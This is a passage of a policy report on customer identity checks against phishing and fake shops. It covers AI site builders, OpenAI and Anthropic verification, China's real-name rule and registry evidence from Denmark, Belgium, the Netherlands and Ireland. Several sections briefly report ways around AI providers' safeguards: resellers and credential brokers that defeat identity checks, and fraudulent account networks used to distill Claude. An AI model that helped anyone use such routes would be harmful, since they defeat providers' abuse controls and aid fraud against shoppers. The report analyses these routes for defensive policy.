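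Other platforms have mostly acted on reports. Vercel restricted access to the pages Okta found and worked with Okta on ways to report more. Aikido reported the DeepSite pages on Hugging Face on 16 October, and all of them were offline or paused by 29 October. Thirteen days is long enough for most phishing campaigns to finish. By comparison, Netcraft gives its median takedown time as 33 minutes.

Even when a phishing page is taken down quickly, attackers can replace it with a slightly different one, using a free account or one that costs $20 a month, according to the email-security firm Cofense, cited in Hackread's *Hackers Exploit Vercel GenAI to Mass-Produce Convincing Phishing Sites*. The countermeasures are plausible, but none of these companies has given a before-and-after count of malicious sites to show whether they work.

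### Identity checks by model providers

Model providers have gone further than site builders. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation checks for developers who wanted its most advanced models. Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that OpenAI's stated purpose was to reduce unsafe use. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes two checks. Business verification can include a company's registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant may act for it. Identity verification requires a physical government document and sometimes a selfie.

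The check a customer faces depends on the product. OpenAI currently requires only business verification from advertisers, so Thornby & Daughter would have to pass as a business before advertising there. A customer who fails a check keeps the access they already had. That makes sense if the aim is to protect the strongest models, but a fraudster who wants product descriptions for jumpers can still generate them.

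OpenAI allows each person to verify only one account or organisation, and may block people who try to verify more, so a fraudster can't use one genuine passport for hundreds of accounts.

Checks are strictest for models that can help people break into computers. Security researchers who want these models must show a government document and pass a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*, which gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to comply. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over a verified account. OpenAI says in *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

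Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government document and a live selfie in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three triggers: using certain capabilities, routine integrity checks, and other safety or compliance measures. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* also mentions accounts that Anthropic has flagged. The verification is risk-based, and customers can't tell in advance exactly what will trigger it. An outside company, Persona, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to decide an appeal.

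Anthropic says it checks customers to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (September 2025) reported that, under one of these policies, Anthropic would refuse any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, wherever the company was based. Anthropic asks a business for its legal name, address, registration number and the applicant's own document, but not for the names of its owners. It therefore has to identify the owners by other means, and many company registers don't publish them.

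OpenAI and Anthropic did not design these checks to stop fake shops, and the checks would rarely reach the people who make such shops. A site builder that uses a model from either company is that company's customer, while the fraudster is the builder's customer, much like someone who registers a domain through a reseller. A model provider could require builders to identify their own users, but neither company's verification page mentions such a condition.

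### China's real-name rule

China imposes a broader legal duty. Its rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, sound and video, took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 9 requires providers to authenticate users' real identity by a mobile phone number, an identity-card number, a company's official registration code or the state's online identity service. Providers may not offer publishing services to anyone whose identity they haven't authenticated. They must also review users' inputs and the system's outputs.

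The rules list text and images but not website code. An AI site builder that wrote Thornby & Daughter's family history and generated the image of the silver-haired knitter would probably still be covered.

A phone number is a much stronger check in China than in most countries, because Chinese phone companies must register each number to an identified person. A country that copied Article 9 without requiring this registration would get only operational verification. Even in China, a fraudster can use a number registered to somebody else.

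Websites on servers in mainland China already need a government filing that names the person responsible, so the AI rule added a second identity check. This makes it hard to tell from China's experience how well such checks work against fraud. The abuse of Tencent's EdgeOne Pages isn't good evidence against the rule either, because the rule covers services offered in mainland China and Tencent also sells EdgeOne abroad.

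Western lawmakers have concentrated on issues other than customer identity. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content but not to identify the people who generate it. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to protect children from AI companions. It would make chatbot companies verify users' ages, which can be done without recording their names.

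### What a check adds to scanning

There is a strong case for putting scanning first, because a scanner can catch a bank's logo above a password box no matter who put it there. Builders can also scan better than outsiders. Trend Micro found that automated scanners visiting the fake robot tests saw only the test, and the DeepSite pages were designed to hide from such scanners altogether. A builder has the code on its own servers and the request that produced it, so neither trick should work against it.

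Scanning is much less effective against Thornby & Daughter, which doesn't imitate anyone. An identity check wouldn't reveal that fraud either, but it might deter the fraudster or leave a record that could help trace them.

Customer checks help more against people who open a new account after each takedown, provided that the builder lets each person verify only one account. If a stolen or hired identity cost $20, the operators of the game-cheat pages would have needed $3,500 for their 175 Hugging Face accounts and about $31,000 for their 1,557 GitHub accounts. They could have put more pages on each account, but then a single report would have led the platform to every page on that account.

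Builders should probably first try linking accounts through payment cards, network addresses and reused code, since that puts no burden on honest customers. It works less well on free plans, where there is no card.

### Open-weight models and resold accounts

A fraudster doesn't need an account with any AI company to use an *open-weight* model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own or rented machines. Nobody checks the user's identity, reads the prompts or can withdraw the model later. Bordjiba and De la Hoz found copies of v0 on GitHub, along with guides to building similar tools. Norton notes that customers of many ordinary builders can download a design and finish it with another model.

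Criminals also sell their own tools. Malwarebytes' *AI-powered phishkit arms criminals with account-hijacking tools in 10 minutes* (2026) describes BlueKit, a phishing kit with AI built in. Its makers have no reason to verify customers' identities. However, buying a kit leaves a payment trail, unlike using a free site builder.

Customers can also avoid checks by buying resold access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that spread customers' requests across large networks of fraudulent accounts, so closing one account has little effect. The buyers were AI companies copying Claude's abilities. When Anthropic released a new model, one of them, MiniMax, redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Sellers also offer Claude accounts to ordinary users on the shopping site Taobao and on Telegram, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting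 Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*.

Some suppliers in the grey market for AI model access already specialize in defeating customer checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists suppliers of phone numbers for sign-up checks and brokers who create false credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* reports that sellers also have a way around Anthropic's identity checks. A phisher who used such a service would not have to show an identity document, but the same article reports that the resellers harvest their customers' data.

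Tom's Hardware also gives the best-known figure, about 24,000 fraudulent accounts linked to Chinese AI companies. Anthropic disclosed these accounts in February 2026, two months before it began asking for documents, so they don't show that document checks fail. A campaign reported in June involved thousands more fake accounts, but Anthropic was checking only some of its customers. It is still unclear how well the checks work against resellers.

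AI site builders appeal most to people with little technical skill, who would have the most trouble installing a model or finding a reseller instead. A check at an AI company would therefore deter some beginners but have little effect on organised groups. It would probably deter fewer people as open-weight models became easier to use.

### Generation or publication

Somebody who makes a fake shop on their own laptop still needs a host to put it online, so a check at publication would cover the shop whether the fraudster used Lovable, an open-weight model or no AI at all.

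Verifying customers only when they publish a site, or only when the site collects passwords or payments, would inconvenience fewer honest people and cost less. Most people who try a builder are presumably experimenting, and many never publish anything. A student trying out the tool would not have to show a passport. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, 100 publish a site and 10 of those sites collect passwords or payments. At $2 a check, the builder would spend $2,000 to verify everyone at sign-up, $200 to verify only those who publish and $20 to verify only those whose sites collect passwords or payments.

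The cheapest check, which covers only pages with login or payment forms, would have missed the Lovable page in the February 2025 campaign. That page collected no passwords because it sent visitors to a fake login hosted elsewhere. A builder would also need to check pages that redirect visitors to unfamiliar domains and customers who publish many sites in a short time. Thornby & Daughter would be checked when it connected a payment firm, which would ask for much the same documents anyway.

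A duty on AI builders alone would also be easy to avoid. KELA found that the makers of the Lovable-built government pages had put them on newly registered lookalike domains, and Lovable's customers could move their code to an ordinary host that doesn't check who they are. Lawmakers would have to decide which companies count as AI builders, since Webflow, Squarespace and others now sell AI tools alongside tools for building sites by hand. A duty on whoever publishes the site would avoid that question, but it would cover every web host, including small ones.

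The prompts used to generate a site are still useful evidence. The request to reject a victim's first password was a better reason to demand identification than anything visible on the finished page. An AI site builder can use prompts to decide which customers to check when they press "publish", but a host that receives only the finished files can't.

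## Measured effects where registrant checks were introduced

Hosts and AI site builders have barely begun to check identities, so the best evidence about results comes from domain registries. A registry knows every name under its ending and can count fraudulent sites before and after it changes its rules, as Denmark's registry did for fake shops.

### Fake shops under .dk

In November 2017, 3,075 active .dk web shops, or 6.73 percent, were probably fraudulent, according to *Significantly fewer scam web shops in the .dk zone* (2018) by DIFO, the organisation behind the Danish registry, now called Punktum dk. By the end of March 2018, the number had fallen to 475. DIFO then tightened its checks on foreign customers further, and its *More than 3000 suspected scam web shops closed down* put the number left at about 50, or 0.12 percent of .dk shops.

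These shops looked normal but sold counterfeit goods, and some existed only to collect card details. Like Thornby & Daughter, they depended on nobody knowing who ran them.

Before the change, the registry validated foreign registrants by letter. From November 2017, Danes had to log in with NemID, the national electronic identity that MitID has since replaced. The registry scored foreign customers for risk, using international spam data and lessons from more than 2,000 court seizures of domains. DIFO's *Increase trust* (2018) describes three outcomes. Customers with no warning signs got a working domain at once, low-risk customers got one but had 30 days to prove their identity, and high-risk customers had to prove it before the domain worked. The registry did not check what the shops were selling.

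By June 2018 DIFO had removed 3,816 domains because their holders had not documented their identity. Its slides mention only four customers whose documents it had rejected, so most of the others apparently never sent any. The check therefore worked mainly because fraudsters gave up their domains when asked for proof. This is little evidence of how well the registry's staff would have spotted a good forgery, which is easier to make now than in 2018.

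DIFO describes its first percentage, 6.73, as a share of active web shops and its second, 1.03, as a share of "all active websites". "Websites" is probably a slip for "web shops", because 3,075 is 6.73 percent of about 46,000 and 475 is 1.03 percent of about the same number. The German consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale reports the 6.7 percent as a share of all Danish websites, which makes the original problem sound far bigger than it was. DIFO's slides also give 0.28 percent for the starting point, presumably as a share of all .dk sites.

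A bigger weakness is that the registry was reporting on its own policy. It commissioned an outside firm, EIT DK, to count domains *suspected* of infringing intellectual property. There was also no control group. EIT DK fully examined only .dk and .se, so its figures for other endings are a poor comparison. Danish prosecutors were also seizing domains through the courts, which caused some of the fall.

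A registry can remove many fake shops without asking every buyer for identification, as happened in the Netherlands. SIDN's *Fake webshops taken off line much sooner* reports that detection software and cooperative registrars helped take down more than 5,000 fake .nl shops in 2018. That figure doesn't measure how many fake shops remained, and the ones taken down had already been open to customers.

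The number of suspected fake shops on Denmark's .dk domain fell by 85 percent in about four months, and the registry removed thousands of domains through the checks it credits for the fall. This is strong evidence that the checks cleared fake shops out of .dk. The evidence that Danes lost less money is much weaker, because DIFO did not trace where the operators went next.

The improvement seems to have lasted. In 2025 Punktum dk, which had about 1.3 million domains, contacted 953 registrants about suspected abuse. It received 120 complaints and suspended 12 domains, nine of them for inaccurate contact details. Danish telecom companies were blocking 3,578 domains under court orders, including seven .dk names and 1,009 .com names. That comparison somewhat overstates .dk's advantage, since a Danish court can order the registry to suspend a .dk domain and has less need to have it blocked.

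Denmark also publishes the names of most registrants, and Punktum dk's *We work for safety on the internet* links the fall in fake shops to both that openness and the identity check. Nobody has measured their effects separately.

### How Belgium decides whom to check

Belgium's domain registry asks only suspicious registrants for proof. Until 2020, a .be registrant with doubtful details had 14 days to correct them while the website stayed up, which was enough time to defraud people. In November 2020, the registry began checking details before activating domains, according to DNS Belgium (2020).

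The first system used rules that staff wrote by hand, each with a weight of one, two or three. The registry held a domain if its total reached a threshold, which selected 15 to 20 percent of new registrations. The totals were so coarse that the registry could hold more domains than staff could deal with at one threshold, but let suspicious domains through at the next one up.

In March 2024 DNS Belgium added RegCheck, a machine-learning model it had developed with SIDN. The two registries presented the model at the KDD 2025 conference. Thomas Daniels, one of its developers, explained how it works to a meeting of network operators (RIPE, *Security Transcript*, 2025).

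The developers first sorted 1.4 million past registrations into malicious and benign. A registration counted as malicious if DNS Belgium had revoked the domain, a trusted source had listed it, or the registrant had ignored a request for identification for 120 days. It counted as benign if the registrant had passed the identity check, or if the domain had been active for a long time without reports of abuse.

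The model then identifies features that distinguish the two groups, using only information the registry has at the time of sale. These include addresses whose parts don't match, the past records of the registrar, email provider and country, and patterns in the domain name, such as a number at the end. Domains bought just after their previous owners let them lapse are also riskier, which is consistent with BogusBazaar's preference for them.

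A large set of decision trees combines these features into a score between 0 and 1 within milliseconds. If the score is above a threshold, the buyer owns the domain but can't use it until they prove their identity.

DNS Belgium sets the threshold for checking registrations according to how many checks its staff can handle. The registry receives about 550 new registrations a day. If staff can handle 150 checks a day, the developers test possible thresholds on 90 days of past registrations and choose one that keeps the seven-day average at or below 150. Checks don't stop at 150 on a busy day, because a fraudster could then use up the quota with obviously suspicious registrations and get the next one through unchecked.

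Thornby & Daughter might well get past RegCheck with an ordinary name, a real address and a common email provider. The developers designed the model to catch individual frauds because .be sees few bulk campaigns, but it can judge only the registration data. In DNS Belgium's *Blocking suspicious domains before they go live* (2025), head of research Maarten Bosteels acknowledges that a registration can look fine and the site can be running a fraudulent shop a few weeks later.

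### The 30 percent fall

In the seven months after RegCheck's launch, DNS Belgium revoked 30 percent fewer domains than in the same months of the previous year. The registry describes this as a 30 percent fall in fraudulent registrations, though it counted revocations.

The registry was already checking 15 to 20 percent of registrations the year before, so the figure measures what better selection added, and possibly wider selection too, rather than the effect of identity checks as such. If RegCheck holds more domains than the old rules did, some of the improvement comes from checking more people. Phishing also varies from year to year, and there was no comparison group to show what would have happened under the old rules.

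Daniels also cites as a sign of success that registrants with higher scores are less likely to complete the identity check. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the developers trained the model to treat people who ignore the check as malicious. It should therefore be good at predicting who will ignore the check, whether or not they are criminals. As Daniels says, some honest buyers are in no hurry to use their domain.

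The same problem affects the registry's estimate that holding roughly 30 percent of registrations catches 80 percent of the fraudulent ones, because nobody can find out how a domain would have been used if it never went live.

### How many honest buyers a check stops

The 80 percent is less impressive when one considers who else the system stops. Suppose a registry receives 20,000 registrations in a month, roughly Belgium's volume in 2020, and assume that 1 percent of them are fraudulent.

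- There are 200 frauds and 19,800 honest registrations.
- The registry holds 30 percent of all registrations, which is 6,000.
- It catches 80 percent of the frauds, which is 160, and misses 40.
- The other 5,840 held registrations are honest.

About one in 38 held domains is fraudulent. RegCheck still does better than random selection, which would find only 60 frauds in 6,000 registrations. But honest registrations outnumber fraudulent ones so heavily that even a good filter mostly stops honest people, who then have to find a document and wait.

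The result depends heavily on how common fraud is, which varies widely between domain endings. At the low end, SIDN Labs (2023) counted about 372,000 new .nl registrations between February and June 2023, of which Netcraft reported 488 for phishing. That is 0.13 percent, excluding fake shops and anything Netcraft missed. At the high end, Interisle found 10 percent of 2025's new registrations under generic endings on blocklists and projected 20 percent.

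The table repeats the sum for each rate and assumes that the filter performs equally well everywhere, which it probably wouldn't.

| Fraudulent share of 20,000 registrations | Frauds caught | Honest registrations held | Frauds among those held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 21 | 5,979 | 0.35% |
| 1% | 160 | 5,840 | 2.7% |
| 10% | 1,600 | 4,400 | 27% |
| 20% | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53% |

The registries that have gone furthest with identity checks run national domain endings with fairly little abuse, while ICANN's contracts require no identity check at the endings where it would find the most fraud. A check could therefore be worthwhile under a cheap generic ending even if it is a nuisance under .nl.

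### The opposite choice in the Netherlands

SIDN also uses RegCheck, but sets it to raise few false alarms, whereas DNS Belgium prefers to catch as many frauds as possible. Van den Hout and Geens (2023) explain in *Registry collaboration on detecting malicious registrations* that every new .nl domain goes live immediately and the software scores it afterwards.

RegCheck flagged 2,293 of the 372,000 registrations that SIDN Labs counted. SIDN's analysts reviewed 2,083 of these and judged 425, about one in five, to be high-risk. But RegCheck had flagged only 46 of the 488 domains that Netcraft reported for phishing, under 10 percent.

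Fewer than 5 percent of Dutch registrants respond when SIDN asks them for proof of identity, which makes them as unresponsive as the Danish fraudsters were. In one of SIDN's two procedures, RegCheck's alarms led SIDN to send this request to 258 registrants, who held 1,100 domains, and ten proved who they were.

SIDN's approach leaves nearly all honest buyers unaffected but lets most phishers through. DNS Belgium's stops most phishers but requires several thousand extra checks a month. Neither registry has found a setting that stops most phishers without burdening more honest buyers.

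### What Ireland's entry rule changes

Ireland has long limited .ie domains to people and businesses with a connection to the country, whereas anyone can register a .nl or .be domain. In *ccTLD Phishing Characterisation*, Moura, Daniels and colleagues compared phishing under the three endings, using Netcraft's reports of more than 28,000 domains.

The last row of the table divides their counts by the size of each ending and the length of the period.

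| | .nl | .be | .ie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can register | Anyone | Anyone | Those with a link to Ireland |
| Registered domains | 6.1 million | 1.7 million | 330,100 |
| Phishing domains | 25,389 in 9.7 years | 2,810 in 3.8 years | 555 in 4.1 years |
| Phishing domains a year per 10,000 registered | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

The rates are nearly identical because most of these phishers didn't register the domains they used. Across the three endings, about 80 percent of the phishing domains were old ones that attackers had probably broken into, like the bakery's site, and a strict entry rule can't stop break-ins.

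Ireland's rule did affect phishing on domains bought for the purpose. Under .nl and .be, attackers who imitated a national company usually bought a new domain with a convincing name, and the median age of such a domain when Netcraft reported it was 2.5 days for .nl and two for .be. This pattern is absent under .ie, where attackers can't easily register new names, although some have done so with forged documents. So .ie has little phishing on purpose-bought domains but as much phishing per domain overall as .nl and .be. That might be because .ie domains more often belong to businesses with websites worth hacking, but Moura and colleagues didn't test this.

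Stopping domains bought for phishing may still be worth more than their number suggests. Only 58 of the 1,054 companies that phishers imitated under .nl were Dutch, but those 58 accounted for 6,084 domains, almost a quarter of the total. A Dutch bank's customers are much more likely to trust a .nl address with the bank's name in it than a florist's hacked site.

The 80 percent figure contrasts sharply with Mashood and Nabeel's finding that attackers created about nine in ten malicious domains. Their data come from 2026 and cover all endings, including the cheap generic ones that attackers buy in bulk, while the three-country data stop in 2023. Each finding can be true of the part of the market it covers, and together they suggest that registrant checks would prevent a much larger share of abuse under .top than under .ie.

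### What attracts phishers to a registrar

Instead of following one country over time, Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, compared many sellers at once.

The study began with 108,000 domains from three phishing lists between August 2023 and January 2024. Domains counted as maliciously registered if they were at most 90 days old when listed and a registry or registrar suspended them within a month. About 28,000 qualified. Price and service data covered only some registrars, which left 14,474 domains for the analysis.

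The researchers recorded 73 features of each seller, such as prices, discounts, payment methods, free extras, checks on customers and speed of takedown. They found many of these by starting to buy domains and stopping before payment. Of 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email, but only six checked that a phone number worked. Two refused to sell "facebook-login-page" as a domain name, while another registrar's automatic suggestions recommended that name for an official Facebook login page.

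The researchers then combined the features they considered most relevant into 14 variables and ran a regression. Its unit was the *pair* of registrar and ending. For example, NameSilo and .top formed the worst pair, with 1,807 phishing domains. The model, a negative binomial regression, suits counts that vary enormously, and it has this form:

log(expected phishing domains) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

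Each x is a feature and each b is its estimated coefficient. Because of the logarithm, adding one unit of a feature multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by e^b. Free hosting has a coefficient of 0.63, and e^0.63 is about 1.88, so pairs with free hosting had 88 percent more phishing domains than otherwise similar pairs.

| Feature of the registrar or ending | Coefficient | Phishing domains |
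|---|---|---|
| Each extra dollar of discount | 0.40 | 49% more |
| Each dollar off the registration price | 0.07 | 7% more |
| Free web hosting | 0.63 | 88% more |
| Interface (API) for opening accounts or buying domains | 1.61 | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who can register, or how | −1.01 | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −1.21 | 70% fewer |

The study's abstract applies the 49 percent figure to each dollar off the fee, but the estimate is for each dollar of *discount*. Price has a separate, much smaller coefficient. Phishers still buy cheaply. Nearly half the phishing domains cost $2 or less, and ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) gives an average price of $4.71 for phishing domains, against $8.62 for legitimate ones.

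The "restrictions" figure is easy to misread as the effect of identity checks. It combines 14 yes-or-no features, only one of which is a requirement to show identification. The others include requirements for a local address, membership of a profession, ties to a region or community, or a minimum age, as well as limits on content. A domain ending reserved for lawyers counts as restricted, and so does one that bars certain nationalities. ICANN credits the 63 percent to identity verification, delays before activation and checks on business customers, but the regression can't separate their effects from those of the other features.

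### Why these are associations

Nosyk and colleagues compared sellers that already differed in many ways, so a coefficient can reflect a difference they didn't measure. For example, registrars that offer free security certificates had 81 percent fewer phishing domains than others. The free certificates probably don't deter phishers, who can get them from Let's Encrypt anyway. Registrars that offer them probably also differ from others in some other way that explains the result.

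The regression's 1,066 pairs also came from only 31 registrars. A feature such as an API usually belongs to the registrar as a whole, so much of the estimates' apparent precision comes from counting the same companies many times. NameSilo alone sold 5,751 of the 14,474 phishing domains, so any feature it offers will tend to look attractive to phishers.

None of the 14 variables measures how many domains each pair sells in total. A domain ending open only to lawyers will have few phishing domains partly because it has few domains of any kind.

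A second model addresses some of these problems by comparing the phishing domains with 15,400 legitimate ones and allowing for differences between registrars and between domain endings. In this model, registration restrictions reduce the odds that a domain is malicious by about 19 percent, and each dollar of discount raises them by 1.3 percent. APIs, free hosting, and email or phone checks have no clear effect.

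The two models answer different questions, so the second doesn't simply refute the first. Registrars with an API may attract phishers, but they also attract honest customers, and a registrar that closed its API might lose both. The change in the email result matters for policy because governments want ICANN to require email checks before a domain goes live. The 70 percent reduction supports that requirement, but it disappears in the comparison with honest customers.

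### Price and friction compared with identity

The first model's coefficients, taken at face value, give each measure a dollar equivalent. Restrictions have about the same association with phishing as removing $2.50 of discount or raising the price by $15. Ending open API access corresponds to removing $4 of discount. These conversions have all the weaknesses of the regression, but they suggest that a registrar could get much of the benefit by ending its promotions and making new customers wait for bulk tools, without verifying anyone's identity.

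Faster takedowns had much less effect. The researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, and those domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes, compared with 61 minutes for domains they hadn't reported. Other people had probably reported many of them already. In the regression, how quickly a registrar suspended domains had almost no association with how many phishers it attracted. Phishers can steal enough in an hour to pay for a $2 domain.

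The effect of verifying identity is hard to separate from the effect of making registration more difficult. Most of the Danish fraudsters and nearly all the suspicious Dutch registrants never replied to the checks, so they might have given up just as readily if the registries had asked for a deposit or a phone call. The effect is also hard to isolate in China, where the registry both tightened its document requirements and raised the minimum price of a .cn domain from about 15 cents to $10. ICANN notes that .cn remains among the most abused domain endings even though its registry, like Denmark's, checks identity.

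DNS Belgium could help settle the question with data it already collects, by comparing domains that score just below RegCheck's threshold, which go live at once, with those just above it, which wait for proof of identity. The two groups should otherwise be much alike. If the registry also randomly assigned some of the held domains to a simple delay or a phone number check instead, it could measure how much the identity document adds.

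## Displacement to other domain endings, registrars and free hosting

The Danish and Belgian registries reported falls in abuse under their own endings, but a fraudster who gives up a .dk name can buy a .com within minutes. To know whether a check protects shoppers, researchers also need to measure abuse elsewhere. They have rarely done so, and the best-documented case comes from China.

### How spammers left .cn

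For much of 2007 and 2008, China's registry, CNNIC, sold .cn names for one yuan, or 10 to 15 cents, and asked for few documents. Spammers liked these cheap names, often near-random strings, which they could abandon once blocklists caught up. On 11 December 2009 CNNIC announced new rules, which it began enforcing three days later. According to Krebs on Security (2010), applicants now had to submit a written form, a business licence and an identity card, and private individuals could no longer register .cn names. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

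In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, Liu, Levchenko and colleagues measured what the spammers did next. From November 2009 to March 2010 they collected the web addresses in three streams of spam, two of which came from decoy domains that received no genuine email. They also looked up the registration dates of 1,000 randomly chosen domains from the spam to see when spammers bought names as well as when they used them.

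New .cn registrations almost disappeared within days of the announcement. Spammers had rarely bought .ru names, but they suddenly bought many in mid-December. By mid-January they were registering as many names under .ru as they once had under .cn. Their purchases under .com, .net and .org held steady.

The .cn names that spammers already owned kept appearing in spam for another six weeks, which suggests that the spammers were using up a cheap stock. Then, within one week in late January, they replaced those names with .ru names. The total volume of spam did not change.

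Other observers also saw spammers move from .cn to .ru. Virus Bulletin's *Spammers move from China to Russia* (2010) cited research by the security firm Symantec, which found that .cn had almost vanished from spam and that .ru names appeared in 40 percent of messages on some days. Krebs on Security reported that spam traps run by the Internet Systems Consortium picked up about 1,870 recently registered names for rogue pharmacies in 24 hours in late March. Of these, 1,366 were .ru names, 491 were .com and 18 were .cn.

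It isn't clear how much of this the identity documents caused, because CNNIC changed the price at the same time. Liu and colleagues thought cost mattered most, since the spammers moved to the next-cheapest ending. But the one-yuan offer dates from 2007 and 2008, so the price may already have risen before the change. Much of the fall in .cn registrations also came before the announcement, which made the researchers suspect that some spammers had advance warning.

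Virus Bulletin pointed out that CNNIC's rules still helped honest owners of .cn names, who could expect overzealous filters to block fewer of their emails and websites. Russia planned to require a passport copy or company papers for .ru names from 1 April 2010, and Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, hoped spammers would leave .ru as well. The study's data stop in mid-March, so they show what happened after CNNIC tightened its rules but not after Russia did.

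### Pharmacy names at eNom

Liu and colleagues also studied eNom, a registrar that removed bad customers without changing its rules for new ones. eNom held more than 8 percent of the world's domain registrations at the time, and critics had long accused it of ignoring complaints about illegal online pharmacies. In September 2010 it agreed to let LegitScript, a company that vets internet pharmacies, identify the offenders among its customers.

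The researchers had a list of 14,286 .com names that spam advertised in the following weeks and that led to pharmacies. eNom had registered 1,223 of them. By late January it had suspended 825, or 67 percent. Another 151, or 12 percent, had moved to a different registrar, 190 were still active at eNom and 57 had dropped out of the .com system.

A hundred of the names that moved went to one registrar, Realtime, within three days in October. All belonged to a single pharmacy network, RX-Promotion, which was probably trying to get its names out before eNom suspended them. Moving a name takes time and draws attention, so Liu and colleagues think spammers moved only names they had invested in, for example by getting them to rank well in search engines.

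The 67 percent overstates the effect of the agreement, because spam domains also disappear at other registrars. Of the 13,063 pharmacy names registered elsewhere, 47 percent disappeared from the .com system before they were due to expire, compared with 72 percent at eNom, including the 57 names that dropped out. If eNom's customers were otherwise similar to those of other registrars, the agreement removed about a quarter of eNom's pharmacy names, or nearly half of those that would have survived without it.

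The suspensions also came late. eNom made most of them on 22 December, at least 52 days after the researchers had last checked the spam for these names. An earlier study of the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, found that the domains the botnet advertised were in use for less than six days on average, so many of the pharmacies had probably finished with their names before eNom acted.

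The action at eNom made spammers lose names they had paid for, which CNNIC's change had not done. But fewer than one in ten of the pharmacy names had been registered at eNom, and neither measure appreciably reduced the overall activity.

### Registrars that sell the most malicious names

Today's market is also concentrated, so it is tempting to regulate only a few large sellers. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, sent ICANN's board Interisle's full study of generic names created in 2025. It found that five registrars sold half of the names that later appeared on blocklists. The table also includes NiceNIC, a smaller registrar with the highest rate.

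| Registrar | New generic names in 2025 | Malicious and blocklisted by 30 April 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynadot | 4.90 million | 1,029,018 | 21.0% |
| Gname | 2.48 million | 997,771 | 40.2% |
| Namecheap | 10.20 million | 816,805 | 8.0% |
| NameSilo | 3.03 million | 621,268 | 20.5% |
| GoDaddy | 12.37 million | 586,799 | 4.7% |
| NiceNIC | 0.18 million | 157,970 | 87.6% |

GoDaddy and Namecheap are on the list mainly because they are so large. At NiceNIC and seven other registrars, more than half of the new names were malicious. Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity*, where Interisle publishes its running counts, attributes about 164,000 phishing domains to NiceNIC between May and July 2026, roughly one in seven of those reported. These rankings depend on the choice of blocklists, and ICANN has warned that they can differ widely, according to Domain Name Wire's *Report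 names commonly used TLDs for phishing attacks* (2025).

Strict rules at the top five registrars would therefore cover half of the problem at first. That share might soon fall, because Rose and Aaron found malicious names at 2,684 registrars, 88 percent of all those with ICANN accreditation. Some companies hold hundreds of accreditations each, so there are fewer independent sellers than that, but a phisher would still have plenty to choose from.

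Organised criminals already spread their purchases across registrars and domain endings. Funnull, a content-delivery network that serves fraudsters in Southeast Asia, registered runs of numbered names such as 00044.pink to 00099.pink, which it bought on a single day from three registrars. It also spread neighbouring numbers across several endings. A customer with accounts at three registrars loses very little when one of them closes its account.

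On 29 May 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Funnull, which made it illegal for American companies to deal with it. Funnull then registered thousands more .loan names, including large sets at registrars based in the United States. The ban covered every American registrar, so Funnull only needed to avoid being recognised, not to find a lenient registrar. An identity check might have made that harder, though such an organisation would surely have used a front person or a shell company.

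### Free subdomains as a refuge

Phishers who find domain names too expensive or too difficult to buy can use a free subdomain, an address under a host's own name. Freenom, a registry, gave away names under endings such as .tk until it closed. Interisle found that phishers then moved partly to cheap new generic endings and partly to subdomains, which accounted for 24 percent of phishing attacks in 2023–24. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape Studies* reports that the new endings' share of phishing domains rose from 25 to 42 percent.

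The subdomains' share has since fallen, as the Cybercrime Information Center's yearly figures and its latest quarterly count show.

| Period | Phishing attacks | On free or cheap subdomains | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to April 2025 | 1,963,390 | 202,585 | 10% |
| May 2025 to April 2026 | 4,251,720 | 432,990 | 10% |
| May to July 2026 | 1,450,117 | 102,947 | 7% |

Strutt and Piscitello say the drop to 10 percent came largely from Google cutting phishing on Blogspot, its free blogging service. Domain Name Wire reports that abuse rose at the same time on free Webflow and Vercel addresses, though evidently not by enough to offset the drop. Google's clean-up therefore seems to have displaced only some of the phishing on free subdomains.

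The drop in subdomain abuse did not last. Interisle's *Cybercrime Supply Chain Studies* (2026) counted more than 1.1 million subdomain addresses used in phishing, malware and spam attacks, 67 percent more than a year earlier. That increase implies about 660,000 in the 2025 study, down from nearly 1.2 million in the 2024 study. The total had almost returned to its old level within two years, mostly through other providers. Nobody has shown that the same phishers moved to these providers. Many may be newcomers, since phishing as a whole more than doubled in the latest full year.

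The 7 percent share would probably rise if registrars began to ask for passports and free hosts did not. Most phishers can still buy a domain name for a dollar or two without showing any identification, so they have little reason to settle for a subdomain of someone else's domain. Interisle recommends identity checks for people who buy names in bulk and a limit on the number of accounts each customer can open at a free host.

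### Which endings Belgian shoppers complain about

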